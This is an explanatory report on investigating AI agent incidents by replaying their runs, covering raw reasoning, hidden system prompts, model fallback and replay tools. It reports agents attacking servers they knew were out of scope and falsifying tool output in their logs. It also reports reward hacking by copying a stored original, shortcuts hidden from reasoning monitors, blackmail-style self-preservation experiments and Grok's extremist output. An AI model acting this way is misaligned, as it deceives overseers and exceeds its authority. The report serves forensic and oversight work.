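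Raw reasoning was more valuable for finding out what the agents knew. Agents that broke into another company's servers often wrote that their task didn't permit it. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued after writing that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The investigators searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. A replay could show how often an agent attacks, but it would be very hard to tell from a count of actions whether the agent knew the attack was forbidden or wrongly believed it was allowed.

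The reasoning also included actions the agents considered but didn't take. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a human, but none did. One wrote "We can notify? No user." Another agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to join. Its actions would have looked the same as those of an agent that never considered joining.

In some cases the reasoning helped to show that the rest of the log was false. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The log shows "SPOOFTEST" instead, and no pause. In its reasoning, the agent was pleased that the fake output had worked. Replaying this run from recorded results would have given the fake output to the model again as if a tool had produced it. The agents put much less effort into disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't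 expect the scorer to see it.

OpenAI used raw reasoning to investigate where the behaviour came from, which no replay of a single run could show. It searched reasoning from millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had increased over the training that contributed to the models involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the stored original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI concluded that rewards like this had reinforced the habit of looking for a way around the task.

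### Can the raw text be trusted?

Raw reasoning is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives afterwards, because the model writes it before acting and can use it to choose what to do. But the reasoning can still leave out important influences on that choice.

Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

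An investigator can also use these figures to estimate how likely it is that an agent took a shortcut when its reasoning mentions none. Suppose the chance is 50% before the investigator reads the reasoning, and that agents never mention shortcuts they haven't taken. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance falls to about 10% with the first rate of silence (0.112 / 1.112), but only to about 27% with the second (0.364 / 1.364). An outside investigator can't choose between these rates without knowing how the provider trained the model.

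A replay without the original reasoning loses the most when an agent's actions look harmless and an investigator could find a warning only in its reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that safety monitoring can fail in this situation.

In the refund case, the raw text might say that the page allows only 30 days but the customer has been patient and deserves the money. The retailer would then hardly need a replay to reject the agent's later claim that the page permitted the refund. If the text says that the page allows 60 days, the agent's explanation becomes more plausible, but the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail experiments looked just as convincing until the researchers resampled them. If the text doesn't mention the page, the retailer should still test the passage, because it may have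 influenced the agent anyway.

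## Which instructions are missing from the user's log, and can they be recovered?

The customer who asked for the coffee machine refund has only the chat. If a consumer group tried to replay the run from it, the model would receive the customer's messages but not the retailer's 30-day rule or its order lookup and refund tools, so the group would be testing a different agent.

### What text does the user's log leave out?

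The largest gap is usually the operator's system prompt. Some operators store a template instead of a finished prompt, and their software fills it in for each conversation. xAI writes the prompts for its Grok chatbot in a template language called Jinja. *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a post on the Chinese developer site Volcengine, reprints a Grok 3 template with two switches. One removes a line about searching the web, and the other adds lines about remembering past conversations. These switches alone allow four versions of the prompt, and personal details can add many more. In 2024, Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, noted that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location.

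Tool definitions can contain instructions too. Anthropic's *Define tools* advises developers to explain in each tool's description when the model should and shouldn't use the tool. If the retailer put its 30-day rule only in the refund tool's description, an investigator who obtained only the system prompt would miss it.

A harness can also add text during the run. In April 2026, Codex gained a feature that keeps the agent working until it judges that it has met a goal or used up its budget. Willison traced the feature mainly to two prompts, one about continuing and one about the budget, which the harness, not the user, inserts at the end of a turn. If an agent took a reckless step late in a long run, an instruction to keep going would be an obvious possible cause.

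Stored memories reach the model in a similar way. The harness may look up notes from earlier conversations and add the ones that seem relevant. The same lookup may return different notes a month later, so the operator has to log the notes that the harness added.

| Text or setting | User | Operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's system prompt | Only if published | Yes | Yes |
| Values filled into a template | Only those the user supplied | If logged | In the finished prompt |
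| Tool definitions | No | Yes, for its own tools | Yes |
| Reminders from the harness | Rarely | If it logs full requests | Yes |
| Retrieved memory | Sometimes | If logged | Yes |
| Thinking and effort settings | Rarely | The settings, but not their wording in the prompt | Yes |
| Other text the provider adds | No | At most a published outline | Yes |
| Model that answered | Sometimes | Usually, from the response | Yes |

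The provider handles all of this text, but as with reasoning, it may delete its copy within weeks.

### What does the provider add?

When a request to Claude includes tools, Anthropic's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the operator's own prompt. *Define tools* outlines this prompt, with the operator's text after the tool definitions and a placeholder for some formatting instructions. Operators therefore know roughly what the model receives, but not the exact wording.

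Anthropic also writes the thinking configuration and the effort level, which controls how much work the model puts into a response, into the prompt. By replaying September's messages at a lower effort level, the retailer changes the model's context as well as how much the model reasons. If a request doesn't specify an effort level, the API applies a default.

OpenAI's API has added text as well. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, and it correctly answered August 15, 2025. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. A model can't learn today's date from its training, and Willison hadn't provided it, so OpenAI must have. Another developer posted what appeared to be the full hidden prompt, which also set a default level of detail for answers. Willison thought it was probably accurate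 but couldn't confirm it.

A hidden date could easily distort a replay of the refund case. Suppose the agent ran on GPT-5 and the customer bought the machine on August 4. When the agent issued the refund on September 20, the order was 47 days old. In a replay on December 5, the order would be 123 days old according to the date in the hidden prompt, and the agent might be less willing to refund it. If so, the retailer would get a lower refund rate even though its own text hadn't changed. The retailer could move every date in the history forward by 76 days, but it would also have to leave out any old reasoning that might mention the original dates.

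It's safer for an investigator to assume that the provider added something to the prompt, although the cryptographer Matthew Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that neither Claude nor OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a system prompt when developers use them through the API. This may be true of a plain request to Claude, but an agent needs tools, and Anthropic documents the system prompt it constructs for them. Willison's date test contradicts Green's claim for the original GPT-5. Green used later models, including GPT-5.5, so OpenAI could have removed the prompt in the meantime. But in 2026, Bolin also described OpenAI's server adding a system message in Codex.

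### What if a different model answered?

A user may not know which model produced a reply. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. Willison, in *GPT-5*, quotes OpenAI as saying that smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Two people could type the same message and get answers from different models. Developers using the API chose the model themselves.

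Safety systems can also switch models. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reports that OpenAI reroutes a Codex request to the less capable GPT-5.2 when a classifier detects signs of hacking. The classifier often flags legitimate work. Codex displays a notice, and the model field in the response log shows the change. OpenAI was rerouting some users when it was still planning to add notifications, according to a company message quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*.

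When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the system silently downgraded requests for help with advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed this restriction deep in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after researchers protested, and promised to make the restriction visible. The API now labels such refusals "frontier_llm". Anyone investigating an AI development agent that ran on Fable 5 in its first days can't rely on the log to show whether its requests were downgraded.

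Operators can also set up model switches themselves and then overlook them. Safety classifiers on several Claude models can decline a request, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how an operator can have the API retry it on another model. The response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where it took over. For about an hour afterwards, the API can send further requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model, and the responses to those requests have no marker. An operator that saves only the text and tool calls would attribute those responses to the wrong model. It also needs to save each response's model field and the list of attempts in the usage data.

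This could plausibly happen to the refund agent. Anthropic warns that a tool parameter asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning might cause a refusal. If the refund tool had such a parameter and the retailer had named a fallback model, the fallback might have issued the refund. It would have acted without the original model's reasoning, which Anthropic says no permitted fallback model can read. By December, the API would have discarded its record of the switch and would try the original model first. To replay the refund decision, the retailer should send the request directly to the model named in the log.

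A full log would also include whether the API streamed the reply piece by piece, because this can change what a fallback model receives. If a model declines partway through a streamed reply, the fallback model gets the text written so far. Without streaming, the API discards that text and the fallback model starts over. Some testing software already keeps part of this information. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* documents how Inspect, the evaluation tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, records which model served each response.

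### When the missing instruction was the cause

On May 14, 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, including questions about baseball salaries. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change, which bypassed the company's review process, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

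No user's chat log contained the instruction. A user who replayed a question about baseball salaries without it would probably have got an answer about baseball, and might have dismissed the original reply as a random error. But people could compare replies across users, and unrelated conversations had produced the same topic, so the cause was probably something they shared, such as the prompt or the model's training. To decide between those two, someone had to run Grok with and without the new instruction. Only xAI could do this, because it was both provider and operator and didn't publish the instruction's wording.

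xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI explained that an update on July 7 had unexpectedly brought a set of old instructions back into use. It remained live for 16 hours.

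This time xAI described a form of counterfactual replay. Its staff ran experiments removing parts of the instructions, and concluded that three lines had led Grok to repeat and reinforce the extremist views of the users it was talking to. The lines were a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

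Willison had already tried to find the cause from the published prompt. On July 10 he suggested two other lines, one telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and one telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. These were reasonable guesses, but he didn't have the operative text. Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness had never appeared in xAI's public prompt history, which xAI updated by hand.

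xAI's explanation is also incomplete, because it gave no rates for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt was enough to explain the episode, since similar changes don't push other companies' models into racism. Bicking's objection is compatible with xAI's result. Removing a line can show that it was necessary for the behaviour in that model, but another model might have ignored the same line. Grok's training may have been just as necessary.

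### How much can a few sentences change?

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured the effect of short additions to an agent's system prompt. They built simulated workplaces in six fields, including medicine and finance, and gave six models tools that could reach sensitive data. Most test requests were attempts to make the agent misuse those tools, sometimes with tricks such as asking it to adopt a persona. They ran each request with the standard system prompt alone, with three added sentences urging caution, and with three added sentences encouraging tool use.

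The table gives the share of runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden tool call:

| Model | Standard prompt | Caution added | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Each figure comes from roughly 750 runs. The cautious sentences helped every model, and all six improvements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Because repeated runs of the same request aren't fully independent, Cartagena and Teixeira also checked using only one run per request and still found all six improvements.

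An investigator can't predict the effect of an instruction from its wording. For example, encouraging DeepSeek to use tools made it safer, mainly because it used them less. It made no tool calls in 35% of those runs, compared with 7% under the standard prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why the instruction reduced tool use.

These requests were designed to tempt the agents, so ordinary tasks may be less sensitive to the prompt. Newer models may be less sensitive too. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 open models and found that larger models and those with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) reacted less to trivial changes in a prompt. Even so, the effects in *Mind the GAP* are large enough to ruin a replay. An investigator who left out the cautious sentences would see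 GPT-5.2 attempt a forbidden call in 69% of runs, whereas the deployed agent did so in 27%.

The missing prompt causes a different problem when the aim is to test the agent's stated reason. The consumer group could give the model a refund tool and run it with and without the passage on the returns page. The comparison could mislead even though both sets of replays would lack the retailer's prompt, because without the 30-day rule the agent might have little reason to refuse anyone. It might issue a refund in 95% of replays with the passage and 93% without it (all rates here are invented), and the group would conclude that the page hardly mattered. In the deployed agent, where the passage had to outweigh a rule against late refunds, removing it might lower the rate from 70% to 30%.

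If the agent attributes its action to its instructions, anyone who doesn't have those instructions can't test the explanation. Suppose the agent had said that it was following a rule about loyal customers. The retailer could delete that rule and run the agent again, but the customer couldn't delete it or even check whether it existed.

### Recovering the instructions

The best source is the exact request the operator sent for the step under investigation. It contains the finished system prompt with every value filled in, the tool definitions, reminders, memories and settings. The operator should save it just before it leaves for the provider, because routing software may change it before then. The provider adds its own text each time the request is sent, so resending it restores the original context only if that text is still the same, which it won't be if it includes a hidden date.

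An operator that didn't save its requests may be able to rebuild them from version control, which keeps every past version of a file. OpenAI keeps part of Codex under public version control, including its basic instructions for GPT-5.5 (Willison links to a fixed version), so anyone who knows which version a user was running can look up the text. If the prompt was built from a template, the operator also needs the values that were filled in. For example, if the retailer's prompt changes with the customer's loyalty status and the log doesn't record that status, the retailer is left with several possible prompts. The operator also needs to know which version of the software assembled the prompt. In the July Grok incident, an update to that software brought back text that was no longer meant to be used.

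An easy way for the retailer to check a rebuilt request is to compare the number of input tokens the provider reports for it with the logged number, including any tokens read from the provider's cache in both. If the replay is 60 tokens short, it is missing something, perhaps a reminder of two or three sentences. Equal counts don't prove that the texts are identical. Both counts also have to come from the same model, because models divide text into tokens differently. In a sample response in *Refusals and fallback*, one request counts as 535 tokens for Fable 5 and 412 for Opus 4.8.

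Published prompts are a weaker source, since the publisher chooses what to include. Anthropic releases most of the system prompts for its chat models, but Willison (2025) points out in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that it left out the ones describing their tools. Those may matter most for an agent. A published template also leaves out the values filled in for a particular conversation, and xAI's public prompt history lacked a line that was in use. None of these releases would help with the retailer's agent, whose prompt belongs to the retailer.

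### Testing a candidate prompt

Sometimes an investigator has a prompt but doesn't know whether the agent was using it. The retailer might hand over a system prompt and say it was in use in September, or an employee might leak a different one. A statistical test can compare the behaviour a candidate prompt produces with the agent's actual behaviour.

The investigator builds a copy of the agent with the candidate prompt, sends the same questions to the copy and the real agent, and measures something about each answer, such as its length or whether the agent issued a refund. Suppose five answers from the real agent have 41, 44, 46, 48 and 52 words, and five from the copy have 58, 61, 63, 66 and 70. The averages are 46.2 and 63.6. If the prompts had the same effect, every way of dividing these ten answers into two groups of five would have been equally likely. There are 252 such divisions, and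 only two produce a gap this large: the actual one and the same one with the groups swapped. The probability of getting a gap this large by chance is therefore 2 in 252, or about 0.8%, so the investigator can reject the idea that the two agents behave the same way.

This method is called a permutation test. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a related method that compares the distributions of text features in two sets of answers. It also mixes the output of two models in different proportions to find the smallest share of changed answers the test can detect. Knowing this limit is useful when an operator changed its prompt partway through the period under investigation. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) presents a general test of whether changing a model's input shifts its outputs. The test doesn't require access to the model's parameters or a list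 of correct answers.

A difference in output doesn't prove that the prompts differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to catch any departure from a reference model, whether the cause is an inserted prompt, further training, or a compressed or replaced model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds that different chips, software versions and routing errors can also affect the output. The investigator can rule out most of these other causes by running the copy on the same day with the same model, provider, settings and tools.

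With the usual threshold, the test rejects the right prompt about 5% of the time (a false positive). It can also fail to reject a wrong prompt (a false negative), which is more likely the less the difference between the prompts affects the behaviour being measured. Based on figures from *Mind the GAP* and the standard formula for comparing two rates, an investigator would need about 21 runs of each version of the GPT-5.2 agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that the cautious sentences were missing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of forbidden calls changed only from 5% to 20%, they would need about 75 runs of each version.

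The choice of questions matters even more. If the candidate prompt lacks the retailer's rule on late refunds, the copy may still answer every question about delivery times exactly as the real agent does. If the rule affects 1 in 50 ordinary questions, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of the affected questions. The investigator should ask about late refunds, because that is the behaviour in dispute. Agreement on those questions would support using the candidate in a replay even if its wording differs elsewhere, but it wouldn't establish that the two prompts are the same. Qin and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt can alter how a model's output depends on particular words even when the output stays the same.

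The test also covers only the current agent. If the retailer has rewritten its prompt since September, a match with the current agent is no evidence of which prompt was used for the refund. To test the September prompt, the investigator would need a batch of conversations saved that month, preferably from many customers, and a model that the provider still offers. One chat about a coffee machine is far too little. If several candidate prompts remain, replaying the refund under each can at least give a range of possible results.

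### Why not ask the model for its instructions?

Green believed that the models he tested through the API had no system prompts, but their output readily claimed that they did, and when he pressed further they generated plausible, invented ones. Even if he was wrong and a prompt did exist, an investigator who received such a text could not tell real instructions from invented ones.

Grok's answers about its instructions during the May incident were no more reliable. It told users that it "was instructed to address the topic", and CNBC got similar replies from several accounts. By Thursday morning it was denying that anyone had programmed it to discuss the subject. xAI's statement that evening supported the earlier answer, but that answer wasn't independent evidence. Grok's replies to CNBC had cited posts on X and news reports about its strange behaviour, so it may have inferred the instruction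 from them.

Willison's question to GPT-5 worked better because he could check the answer without trusting the model. It gave a specific, correct date that it had no other way to know. If the refund agent recites a rule about loyal customers, the retailer can look for the rule in its own files, but the customer can't verify it and can only ask the retailer about it.

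## When does a changed environment spoil a replay?

The retailer's returns page and order database have changed since September, but this may not matter. If the log holds what each tool returned, the replay doesn't need the old environment until the agent makes a tool call that isn't in the log.

### A fifth call with no recorded answer

Suppose that the retailer had stored every tool result, and that the agent made five calls:

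1. It looked up the order.
2. It fetched the returns page.
3. It looked up how the customer had paid.
4. It checked when the courier had delivered the machine.
5. It refunded the $480.

To test the agent's explanation, the retailer deletes the passage about refunds from the recorded page and re-runs the agent from that point. In one replay, the agent makes the same third and fourth calls as before, and the harness returns the logged results for both without using a live system. But the agent's fifth call searches the retailer's internal guidance for "goodwill refunds". The original agent never made that search, so the log contains no result for it, and the replay has diverged.

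The harness could send the search to the live system, but it would get December's guidance. A live answer could be even more misleading if the agent looked up the order again. The original run refunded the coffee machine, so the database now lists the order as refunded. The agent would probably decline to refund it twice, and the retailer might mistakenly attribute that to deleting the passage.

A live service can also respond differently even when its data hasn't changed. In one of the web tasks that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia's API answered the original request but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay.

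The harness also needs a rule for deciding whether a call matches a recorded one. Khatchadourian points out that the order of fields in a request may make no difference to a tool, while a changed account number usually does. A very strict rule would stop a replay because the agent wrote a date in another format, while a loose one could return the record of a different order from the one the agent asked about. The call's position in the run matters too, because the same order lookup should give different answers before and after a refund.

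### How does Chronicle replay part of a run?

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers choose which parts of a recorded run to execute again. The developer marks every "boundary", a point where a rerun could go differently, such as a model call, a tool call or a choice of the next step. Each time the agent reaches a boundary, Chronicle saves an "envelope" with the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers the envelopes for each boundary, so a replay can retrieve the result of, say, the agent's third model call.

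In a full replay, Chronicle plays back the saved output at every boundary. In a "cut-point" replay, the developer runs some boundaries live with new code, and Chronicle plays back the rest. If the retailer wanted to test a new limit on its refund tool, it would play back the model's original refund request and run the tool live. To test the agent's explanation, it would run the model live, replace the page fetch with code that returns the edited page, and play back the other tool results.

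If the agent calls a recorded tool more or fewer times than it did originally, Chronicle stops the replay with an error. The search for goodwill refunds would trigger this error. But the check only counts the calls at each boundary, so it misses changes in their sequence or arguments. If the agent's only order lookup were for another customer's order, the replay would pass the check and the agent would get the original order's record. Chronicle also can't check a call that the developer forgot to mark, which runs live.

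Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded incidents. In one, a request to sell about $1,000 of stock led to the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In another, the agent used an order number as the refund amount. For each incident, they wrote a guarded version of the tool that blocked the unsafe action. They replayed the agent's first model call from the record, then ran the tool and the second model call live. In all six cases, the test failed with the original tool and passed with the guarded one. A full replay couldn't distinguish the two versions because it never ran the tool's code.

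The cut-point tests caught 51 of 192 small changes introduced into the guarded tools to check the tests, and full replay caught none. Of the 141 changes that the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, so no test built from those recordings could have caught them. The other 31 affected only details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

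These results show that the mechanism works, but Chawla and Koul replaced the models with fixed responses, and each agent had only three steps, with no loops or retries. The tests therefore don't measure how often a real agent would request something that isn't in the record.

#### Clocks and databases

Chawla and Koul note an exception for tools that read hidden state, such as a clock or a database. An envelope holds the tool's input and output but not the hidden state the tool read. For example, a tool that reports an order's age will give a different answer in December than it gave in September for the same order number.

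The saved answer is the right one for repeating the original decision, but it becomes wrong when a live part of the replay has changed what the tool would read. For example, the retailer's new limit might block the refund, and the agent then looks up the order to write its reply. If Chronicle serves the lookup saved from the original run, the agent will read that the retailer has refunded $480 and may tell the customer so. To avoid this, the retailer has to run that lookup live too, in a test copy of the database. The same applies to any later step that reads something an earlier live step could have changed.

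### What do other tools do with an unrecorded call?

SymTrace, a system by Luan and colleagues, has a snapshot mode that records each exchange with a model or tool, the order of events, the starting state and the settings. Its replay mode is the playback described earlier, which stops if a request's position or content doesn't match the record and switches to live execution at the step the investigator wants to change.

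SymTrace is stricter than Chronicle before that step because it compares the requests themselves, but it does not control the environment afterwards. The Wikipedia error came from the live part of a replay. SymTrace reproduced the same failure more often than a complete rerun did, and the gap grew with the number of recorded steps it could reuse, from 9.8 percentage points with two or three steps to 17.8 with four to eight and 25.7 with nine or more. A changed environment wasn't the only cause of the remaining variation. In one task, three replays with identical recorded steps produced three different unsupported answers without calling a tool.

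*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a similar switch from recorded to live calls. Its software also restores the agent's working files to the version saved at the switch. This protects a coding agent from later edits to those files, but the software can't restore a website or someone else's database.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that ends a replay by default if the agent makes an unrecorded call or leaves a recorded response unused. The operator can instead let the replay continue with a warning. Unrecorded tool calls then run live only if the operator has permitted that kind of call, with separate permissions for reading data, changing data and causing effects outside the system. These permissions guard against harm, but they don't ensure that the live results are valid for an experiment. For example, a harmless read can return guidance from December when the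 replay is set in September.

Two details of NovaFabric could cause problems for an investigator. For some tools, its lower recording settings keep only a digest of each result, which an investigator can use to check that a page is the right one but not to recover its text. It also has an experimental mode for counterfactual replay in which an edited tool result changes the saved output but never reaches the agent. If the retailer deleted the refund passage this way, it would be comparing two sets of replays in which the agent saw the passage.

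| Software | When a call has no matching record |
|---|---|
| Chronicle | Error if the number of calls at a recorded boundary differs |
| SymTrace, before the step under test | Replay ends |
| SymTrace, from that step on | All calls run live |
| AgentRewind, after the checkpoint | All calls run live |
| NovaFabric, by default | Replay ends |
| NovaFabric, permissive mode | Warning, and tools run live only with permission |

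### Seven meanings of replay

A replay can succeed in one sense and fail in another. In *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, Nakajima (2026) separates seven claims developers make when they say a run "replays". The examples here apply these claims to the refund.

| Sense | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Byte | The stored file | Nobody has altered the log since September |
| Trace | The events and their order | A copy of the log lists the same five calls |
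| Projection | The state rebuilt from the events | The rebuilt record shows a $480 refund |
| Path | The sequence of model calls, tool calls and actions | The agent makes the same lookups again |
| Decision | The conclusion | The agent refunds again, perhaps after different lookups |
| Execution | Recorded results for every call | The run repeats without a live call |
| Environment | The outside world | The customer's account and inbox are as the log implies |

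Nakajima tested some of these claims on 5,540 public ActiveGraph logs of synthetic experiments. ActiveGraph stores every event in order and rebuilds an agent's state from the log. Users can copy a log up to a chosen event and continue from there as a new run. Nakajima assessed every point where users could cut a log this way. A log with *n* events has *n* + 1 such points, which gave 317,296 in total.

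| Purpose of the copy | Sound | Conditional | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the recorded state | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuing the run | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
| Treating the discarded events as if they never happened | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

Every cut was sound for rebuilding the recorded state, because that only requires reading the same events in the same order. But 36,251 cuts separated a model request from its response. The copied log then contains a request that may have finished or failed, or may still be running, so Nakajima does not allow a run to continue from it. In another 120,969 cases, the copied part included a completed model call, and the run could continue only if the software reused the saved response instead of repeating the call.

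These figures describe the layout of the logs, not how often replays fail. The logs contain 36,251 model requests, and exactly one cut splits each request. Every cut that was sound for continuing came before its run's first model request. The verdicts on continuing also assume that the environment still matches the copied part of the log, and Nakajima's software doesn't check this. That assumption is the main difficulty for the retailer, because its page and database have changed.

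When a cut separates a model request from its reply, an investigator can usually cut one event earlier and ask the model again. A refund request is harder to deal with because, if the log ends before the payment company's reply, the retailer has to ask the company whether the money moved.

### Why can't a copied log undo an e-mail?

Suppose the agent also e-mailed the customer to confirm the refund. The next day, the retailer copies the log up to the moment before that e-mail and continues from there with a corrected system prompt. This time the agent passes the request to staff and e-mails the customer that someone will be in touch. The customer has now received two contradictory e-mails, but the new log looks consistent because it contains only the second.

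The e-mail can also spoil the replay, because an agent that searches the live mailbox before replying will find a confirmation that isn't in its history. It might then issue the refund because the confirmation promised one. Sending a correction wouldn't restore the earlier situation, since the customer may already have acted on the first message. A payment system can also move money and then report a failure, so an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened.

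For the purpose in the last row of the table, Nakajima therefore treats a cut as unsound if an irreversible effect came after it. This standard is very strict because Nakajima counts every model call as irreversible on the grounds that it costs money. Model calls account for all 142,894 unsound cuts in that row. A retailer investigating a refund has to consider the e-mail and the payment but can ignore a few cents of model use.

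A replay that continues with live tools can add new effects to those of the original run. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents restored from a checkpoint issue different tool calls from before, which can get past software that blocks duplicate requests. The retailer's payment system might block an exact repeat of the $480 refund but treat a slightly different request as new and pay again. The retailer should therefore connect the agent to test versions of its payment and e-mail tools before letting any replay continue.

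A fresh test system lacks the changes made during the original run. If the harness serves a recorded message that the refund succeeded, the agent will proceed as if it had, but the test system will contain no refund. Luan and colleagues warn that a replay can't safely switch from recorded responses to live calls if later steps depend on a missing change. The retailer would have to repeat the refund in the test system or start from a copy that already includes it.

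A similar mismatch arises when an investigator corrects an agent's history but leaves the damage in the environment. If the retailer deleted the mistaken refund from the history but not from the database, the agent would face a combination that could not have occurred in a real run. To measure the mistake's total effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting before it or changing the history and the environment together. They cite an experiment in which coding agents worked through several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but only 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier work.

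### Edits that matter cause divergence

In a counterfactual replay, the log is most likely to lack a result the agent needs when the edit has changed the agent's behavior. If deleting the refund passage makes no difference, the agent will tend to repeat its recorded calls, and the replay can return the logged results. An agent that did rely on the passage is more likely to try something new that the log doesn't cover, such as searching the internal guidance.

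Leaving those replays out of the results would hide the effect. Suppose the retailer runs 100 replays with the original page and 100 with the passage removed, each starting just after the agent receives the page. A replay ends when the agent refunds the order, passes it to staff or makes an unrecorded call. These numbers are invented:

| | Refund | Passed to staff | Unrecorded call | Refund rate without the unfinished replays |
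|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | 70 | 20 | 10 | 78% (70 of 90) |
| Passage removed | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% (30 of 40) |

If the retailer discards the replays that ended in an unrecorded call, the passage seems to make a difference of only 3 points. Across all replays, removing the passage lowered the share that reached a refund within the record by 40 points and raised the share that ended in an unrecorded call from 10% to 60%. The 10% with the original page comes from the agent's ordinary variation, so the retailer also has to count divergences in the unedited control.

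The complete counts still leave the eventual refund rate uncertain, because an agent that searches the guidance could refund the order afterwards. With the original page, the eventual rate is between 70% and 80%. With the passage removed, it could be between 30% and 90%, depending on how many of the 60 unfinished replays would have led to a refund. Removing the passage might therefore lower the eventual refund rate by as much as 50 percentage points or raise it by as much as 20.

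### Stop at the first changed action, or continue?

An investigator who stops a replay at the first changed action doesn't need the environment's response to that action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) tests a single decision. Its method keeps everything before that decision fixed, edits what the model can see, and compares the model's choices with and without the edit. The paper argues that full reruns are costly and hard to interpret, because later steps may change for reasons unrelated to the edit.

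This is usually the better choice for testing a stated reason. If the agent claims that a passage on the returns page led it to issue the refund, the retailer can learn a lot by removing the passage and checking whether the agent still requests the refund at the same point. But even if the agent does something else at that point, it may still issue the same refund later. And if the retailer tests only one early decision and sees no change, the passage could still affect a later one.

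The retailer has to continue the replay if it wants to know whether the customer would eventually have got the money. The harness then needs a way to answer each new call. One approach is to keep using the recorded inputs. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then replays the user's later messages as originally written. Those messages may no longer fit the conversation. For example, a customer might thank the agent for a refund that it has just refused.

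A test environment can give better answers if its tools work for calls the original agent never made. In the simulated retailer built by Canale and Soulis, every result depends only on the current state and the tool's arguments, so an unexpected lookup still returns the correct answer. Few real companies have such a copy of their systems from the day of an incident, and rebuilding one later may be impossible. Even a restored copy can differ from the original in hidden ways, as the experiment with random tool failures showed.

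Another model can also make up the missing results. OpenAI does this when it tests unreleased models on past work by its own staff's coding agents, because giving those models real tools would be difficult and potentially dangerous, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, says the simulating model can consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of network services. OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. That model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

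A simulated environment can give a realistic answer that is wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a text game simulated by a model that accepted a command the real game doesn't support. The run continued to an apparent success, but its actions failed when the researchers repeated them in the real game. The paper also notes that the original run helps the simulator less when the new run takes a very different path, which is when that help would be most useful for a counterfactual replay.

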